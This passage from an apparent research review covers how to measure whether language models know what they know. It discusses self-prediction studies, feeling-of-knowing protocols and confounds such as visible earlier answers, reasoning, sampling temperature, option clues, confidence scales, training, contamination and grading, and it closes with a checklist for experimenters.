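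### Predicting an answer is not predicting whether it is right

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) report the best-known evidence for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own short outputs, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They also trained other models on the same records of those outputs, then tested all the models on new kinds of tasks.

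| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so the models' relative strength can't explain it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent, even with more data. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changed model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time, although no one had trained it to predict the new behavior.

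These results don't conflict with the weak ones on correctness, because the models were predicting something different. Suppose a model would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If it can work out that answer internally, it can report that the answer's second letter is "y". But working out the answer doesn't show the model that the correct one is "Canberra". Binder and colleagues point out that a property of an output depends only on the output, while correctness also depends on the truth, which the model can't access directly. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as how consistently it would give the same answer, and these fail when it is consistently wrong.

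In Binder and colleagues' test, the observer is also less able to make up for lacking A's private information. Knowing that a question is obscure helps anyone predict whether a model will get it right, but is almost no help in predicting the second letter of the answer.

Even when predicting behavior, models do not always have an advantage over outside observers. Binder and colleagues found none when models predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers. Llama predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 percent. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how particular changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. In both cases, the observer did as well as the model predicting itself.

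Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of predictions and did find an advantage for models' explanations of their own decisions. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case. Their predictions were more accurate when they saw the model's own explanation than when they saw another model's explanation of the same decision, even if that other model was stronger. This suggests that models can convey something about how they decide, but the experiment did not test whether they know which of their decisions are wrong.

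*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found, much as the 1986 experiment did, that difficulty predicted results better than self-judgment did. The study tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine kinds of behavior, one of which was how well they would do in different subjects. When the models were shown the exact questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with their own results. The average results of the other models had a correlation of 0.83 with those results.

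Unlike the students, the models predicted their own results less well than the average of others' self-judgments did, which had a correlation of 0.62 with the target model's results. The test could detect little self-knowledge, because only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to one model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat a lack of self-knowledge as less informative here than on behaviors where models differ more.

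### How private does the information have to be?

Nelson and colleagues use "privileged access" for information that other people happen to lack, and distinguish it from information that other people could not possibly have. An open model can only have the first kind, because a researcher can copy the model and read all of its activity. An observer could also learn whether the model knows an answer by asking it the question.

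*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever isn't introspecting, since anyone else could read it just as easily.

Some researchers had suggested that models could report their sampling temperature by looking at their own text. In a test of this, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models judged whether a sentence was generated at a high or low temperature. The models judged their own sentences no better than those of other models, and they nearly always answered "high" after an instruction to write a "crazy" sentence.

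A model could have privileged access to facts that an outsider can also discover, if it can get them with less computation. For example, an observer might need to sample 20 answers to find out how consistently the model responds to a question, while the model might be able to report this in a single reply.

### Adding the control to metamemory tests

A feeling-of-knowing test can use questions on which two models, A and B, disagree. After A fails to recall a set of answers, the experimenter gives both models the recognition test and keeps the questions that only one of them gets right. If A's feeling-of-knowing judgments are higher for the answers A recognizes than for those B recognizes, the judgments reflect more than difficulty shared by both models.

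This takes many questions. If A fails to recall 300 of 2,000 answers and the two models' recognition results agree on 80 percent of those, only the 60 questions where they differ remain. Getting 300 such questions would take about 10,000 in total.

Lucky guesses are a greater problem than usual here. When neither model knows an answer and each picks one of four options at random, exactly one of them will be right 37.5 percent of the time, so the disagreements include many guesses. The experimenter can reduce the number of lucky guesses by giving three recognition tests, with different wrong options each time, and counting an answer as recognized only if the model picks it in all three. A model guessing at random would do that once in 64 tries on average.

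The observer should be a third model, C, rather than B, because the selected questions are ones on which A and B disagree, so B's own memory would mislead it. C should learn from the same record of A's recognition results as A does, then predict A's results on the selected questions. The experimenter could also measure difficulty as the share of ten other models that recognize each answer, then calculate gamma only from pairs of questions with similar difficulty, as Nelson and colleagues did.

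Judgments of learning allow a cleaner control, because the experimenter can decide what each model learns. The protocol proposed earlier for invented facts already uses two copies of an open model, only one of which learns the answer to each question. For this control, the experimenter should flip a coin to decide which copy learns each answer, then compare the two copies' judgments of the same question.

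The copies have the same strength, design and pretraining, and they judge the same questions. Someone who knew the coin flips for half of the facts could not predict which copy had learned each of the others, because the flips are random. If the copy that learned the answer gives "yes" a higher probability than the other copy does on clearly more than half of the questions, the difference must come from what that copy learned.

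To test predictions of later memory, the experimenter could teach both copies every fact, flipping a coin for each one to decide which copy sees it twice and which sees it ten times. As in the earlier protocol, the experimenter would collect the predictions before further training makes the copies forget some answers. For facts that only one copy still remembers, the experimenter would check whether that copy had given the higher prediction. Each copy's predictions would then serve as the outside comparison for the other's, as other people's feelings of knowing did for the students in 1986.

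## Errors that prompts, sampling and training introduce

Comparing a model with an outside observer can show whether its score reflects more than shared difficulty. But the way the experimenter runs the test can still introduce errors into the score, and some of these errors make a model seem to judge its memory well when it doesn't.

### Earlier answers left in view

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each city, then let it answer again. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. It also contained advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

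The model changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was shown. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale, although this provided no new information about the city.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. In an easy task, choosing the even number out of two, the model changed a wrong answer presented as its own 74.5 percent of the time and its real, correct answer 8.8 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

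If every answer gained the same amount of confidence, calibration would suffer but the AUROC would not change. Confidence can't go above 1, though, so answers that started at 0.80 and 0.95 both end up near the top of the scale, where they are harder to tell apart.

When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, which was hidden from it, the model's confidence fell 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated accuracy justified. Telling a model that its recall attempt was wrong might similarly make it underestimate its chance of recognizing the right answer.

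When a model answers many questions in one conversation, it can see its earlier judgments, and these may influence later ones. The simplest control is to open a new conversation for every answer and every judgment. If the design requires the model to see a failed attempt, the experimenter can also run one version that replaces the answer with a placeholder and another that attributes the same answer to a different model.

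### Reasoning before the judgment

If a model reasons while making a feeling-of-knowing (FOK) judgment but not while first trying to answer, it may recall the answer it had failed to give. It can then score well even if it cannot judge whether it knows an answer it can't recall.

Suppose a model fails to recall the answers to 300 questions, but its reasoning during the judgment brings back 60 of them. It says "yes" to those 60 and later recognizes them all. Its judgments on the other 240 don't predict recognition: it says "yes" to half of them, and it recognizes half of the answers in each group. The 300 questions together give 120 × 60 = 7,200 concordant pairs and 60 × 60 = 3,600 discordant ones, so gamma is 0.33, although it is zero for the 240 questions whose answers stayed unrecalled.

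Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how the length of reasoning affects stated confidence. They asked DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence rating. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On the 126 factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 percent.

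GPT-4o-mini also read DeepSeek's reasoning and predicted which answer DeepSeek would give. On the full set of questions, with the longest reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. The reasoning therefore gave an outside reader nearly as much useful information as DeepSeek's own report did.

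Podolak and Verma's results show that a confidence rating given after reasoning may summarize the written reasoning, which anyone could read. They also conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives to estimate it. That conclusion is too strong, because the AUROC on factual questions was already above chance without reasoning, and they tested only confidence stated in words.

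Reasoning can also make self-assessment worse. Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but were not consistently better at telling their correct answers from their errors, and in some series the smallest models did this best. Sha and colleagues attribute the problem to long reasoning that varies little between attempts, which improves performance but hinders self-evaluation. Small models trained on the reasoning of large ones developed the same problem.

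As Liu and colleagues point out, these experiments used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so they provide little evidence about memory for facts. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues) found that training on written reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence. The two results are compatible, because calibration can improve while sensitivity gets worse. Experimenters therefore can't assume in advance whether reasoning will raise or lower a score.

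The experimenter should therefore turn reasoning off for the judgment, or ask for "yes" or "no" as the first word and record its probability. If a model always reasons, the experimenter can save the reasoning, where the developer makes it available, and separately analyze the questions for which the correct answer appears in it. The experimenter can also have a second model predict the recognition results from the reasoning alone. If it predicts them as well as the original model does, the judgments give no evidence of privileged access.

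### Recall is a rate

Whether a model "can recall" an answer depends partly on the sampling temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long. The model gives the correct one a probability of 0.3 and the two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it answers correctly 30 percent of the time and will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 tries. At a temperature of 0.5, it answers correctly about 20 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it gives the same wrong answer every time, so 20 tries reveal no more than one.

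The same question can count as recalled in one laboratory and unrecalled in another if the two sample at different temperatures, even though the model's weights are identical. A test at temperature zero will probably find many cases of recognition without recall, because it counts as unrecalled some answers that the model would often produce at a higher temperature. The experimenter should choose one temperature above zero for the recall test, report it, and publish the success rate for each question.

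Repeated attempts at the same questions do not replace additional questions. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tested models on kinship terms, using 77 items with six attempts at each. GLM-5.1 gave the correct term in 334 of 462 attempts, or 72.3 percent. Treating the attempts as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 76 percent. The study instead resampled whole items, keeping the six attempts at each together, and got an interval of 65 to 79 percent, about as wide as 150 independent attempts would give.

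### Clues in the answer options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options on well-known tests reveal about the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Test | Accuracy from options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
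| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

Using language models to write wrong options seems to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU from four options to ten, and its options reveal the correct answer far more often, relative to chance, than MMLU's do. Any recognition test whose correct answers come from people and whose wrong ones come from a model may have the same problem, since the two may differ in style.

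These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. An options-only test should therefore use the same model as the main experiment. The prompt in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* states that the question is missing and tells the model to use any strategy it needs, which should make the model less likely to refuse to choose.

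Clues can make a metamemory score too low or too high. Like lucky guesses, clues scattered at random make sensitivity look too low. But if the clues are concentrated in one subject, such as sports, a model could score well by saying "yes" to every sports question.

Removing the clues is better than measuring them. An experimenter could write questions in groups of four that share the same four options. For example, four questions could each ask who manufactures a different bus and list the same four companies, with each company correct once. Any rule for picking an answer from the options alone will then be right a quarter of the time on average. Each question still needs its own conversation, or the model could rule out companies it has already chosen.

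The position of the correct answer needs the same care. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, a random shuffle put the correct answer at B in 24 of the 77 items, so always choosing B would have scored 31 percent. Putting the correct answer in each position equally often avoids this. As a further check, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each set of options with a different item's question. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance.

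### Confidence scales

Many experimenters ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on exam questions, mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

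Dai and Wang then changed the scale and calculated the M-ratio, which is meant to measure how much of the available evidence the confidence ratings reflect.

| Model | Share of ratings at the three commonest values (0–100 scale) | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
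| Llama 4 Scout | 81.5% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.6% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90.3% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, ahead of 0–5, 0–10, 0–50 and 0–100. In smaller checks, its advantage over 0–100 stayed the same at three temperatures and when GPT-5.2 received reworded instructions. Models also kept giving round numbers on scales where those numbers were awkward. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a rating clearly outside the range 21 percent of the time.

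These results are strong evidence that models favor a few round numbers. The M-ratios are less convincing because, under the paper's formulas, both d′ and meta-d′ are calculated from the same confidence ratings. Cacioli abandoned the ratio for free recall because of this problem.

The formulas also count a rating as "high" only if it is more than 90 percent of the way up the scale (95 percent in a second analysis). A rating of 95 passes the 90 percent cutoff on a 0–100 scale but fails it on a 60–100 scale, where it is 87.5 percent of the way up. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other rating. If a model kept giving 95 on both scales, the formulas would reclassify its confidence from high to low even though its judgment hadn't changed, which could explain part of the drop in the last column. Comparing AUROCs across the scales would avoid the cutoff.

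An experimenter who can read the probability the model gives to "yes" doesn't need a rating scale. If the software doesn't provide that probability, a scale of 0–20 is a reasonable default. The experimenter should use the same scale throughout and publish how often the model gave each rating.

### Training that changes what a model claims

Developers train chatbots to sound helpful, to admit ignorance or to avoid refusing too often. Training for any of these goals can move the threshold at which a model outputs "I know" without changing which facts it has learned.

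A model might answer 90 percent of questions correctly and make judgments with a d′ of 1. If training makes it cautious, it might say "I know" for 50 percent of its correct answers and 16 percent of its wrong ones. If training makes it bold, the figures might be 98 and 84 percent. Its d′ is 1 in both cases, but its judgments match its results 53 percent of the time when it is cautious and 90 percent when it is bold.

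Some evidence suggests that ordinary chatbot training affects confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the field, reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, possibly because the models that score answers during such training give confident ones higher scores. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers' methods have changed since. Liu and colleagues report that instruction training and temperature also affect self-judgment, but their evidence is the M-ratios that Cacioli has since abandoned, so these effects need to be tested again.

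For open models, an experimenter can give the same recognition test to versions from before and after a stage of training. If the rate of "yes" answers changes but recognition stays the same, the training has changed only what the model claims. For closed models, the experimenter can only report the exact version and date, use a score that depends little on the threshold, and repeat the test after each update.

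### Published questions and search tools

A model's training data may include metamemory test questions, descriptions of the classic experiments, and earlier studies that tested language models. Nelson and Narens's general-knowledge questions have been in print since 1980, and textbooks and articles have described the classic experiments for decades. In *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, Zhong, Song and Li (2026) reviewed 101 papers that tested models on psychological tasks, including memory monitoring.

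Training data could distort results in three ways. A model that has read the questions with their answers will fail too few of them. A model that has read a published multiple-choice test may pick the right option because it remembers the test, which would look like recognition without recall. A model that has read about Koriat's experiments could imitate the participants, giving high ratings to misleading questions because it has learned that people do. The extent of these distortions is unknown, so results on old questions need to be compared with results on new ones.

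The experimenter can test the model on both the published questions and new ones matched in subject and difficulty. A large difference in results would suggest that the model has memorized the published questions. The prompt should not use terms such as "feeling of knowing" or repeat the wording of a famous study. The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what experiment the prompt comes from and what people usually do in it, because a model that gives the textbook result may be imitating it.

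A model that can search the web may reasonably say "yes" because it expects to find the answer, but the experiment is meant to test what the model already knows. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, whose conditions included answering from supplied evidence, finds that a model's self-judgment depends strongly on where its competence comes from, not just on how well it performs. After turning off search and saved memories, the experimenter can check for other added text by asking about events that happened after the model's training ended. The model should fail those questions if no added text reaches it.

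### Marking the answers

A grader that wrongly rejects correct answers distorts the results in the same way as reasoning before the judgment. Suppose a model can recall the answers to 1,700 of 2,000 questions, but for 3 percent of those it always uses a name that isn't in the answer key, such as "Holland" for "the Netherlands". The grader adds these 51 questions to the 300 that the model failed to recall. Because the model knows the 51 answers, it says "yes" and then recognizes them, which makes its FOK judgments look better than they are.

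A grader with strict rules is more likely to mark a correct answer wrong. One grading prompt in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) accepts answers that differ from the reference only in capitalization, spacing and hyphens at the start or end. That rule may suit questions about word forms, but it would reject most alternative names for people and places.

Graders can also be too generous. Chandak and colleagues compared models that grade with the correct answer to models that grade without it. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured agreement with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the correct answer and 0.72 without it. Even a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 0.97 with the answer. When two strong models graded responses to science and general exam questions without the correct answer, more than 80 percent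 of their errors, judged against human grades, were wrong answers marked as right.

A model can appear to fail at recall because the question is vague. When Chandak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, they had to discard more than half, often because the question was too vague without its options. A model that gives a reasonable but different answer to such a question hasn't failed to recall anything. Starting from questions written for short answers is safer. Only the unrecalled questions enter the final score, and there may be just a few hundred, so a person can check them all.

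### A checklist for the experimenter

1. Write new short-answer questions, and list every acceptable name for each answer.
2. Give each group of four questions the same four options, and test the model on the options alone.
3. Turn off search and saved memories, and check with questions about events after training ended.
4. Record the model version, date, full prompt, temperature and reasoning setting.
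5. Ask each question 20 times at one temperature above zero, in new conversations.
6. Grade the answers with a model that has the answer key, and check every unrecalled question by hand.
7. Ask for the judgment in a new conversation, with reasoning off and no options visible. Record the probability of "yes", or a rating from 0 to 20.
8. Give the recognition test in another new conversation, with the correct answer equally often in each position.
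9. Report AUROC or gamma together with the rate of "yes", and resample whole questions to get confidence intervals.
10. Repeat the test with a second wording, and compare the model's predictions with an outside observer's.
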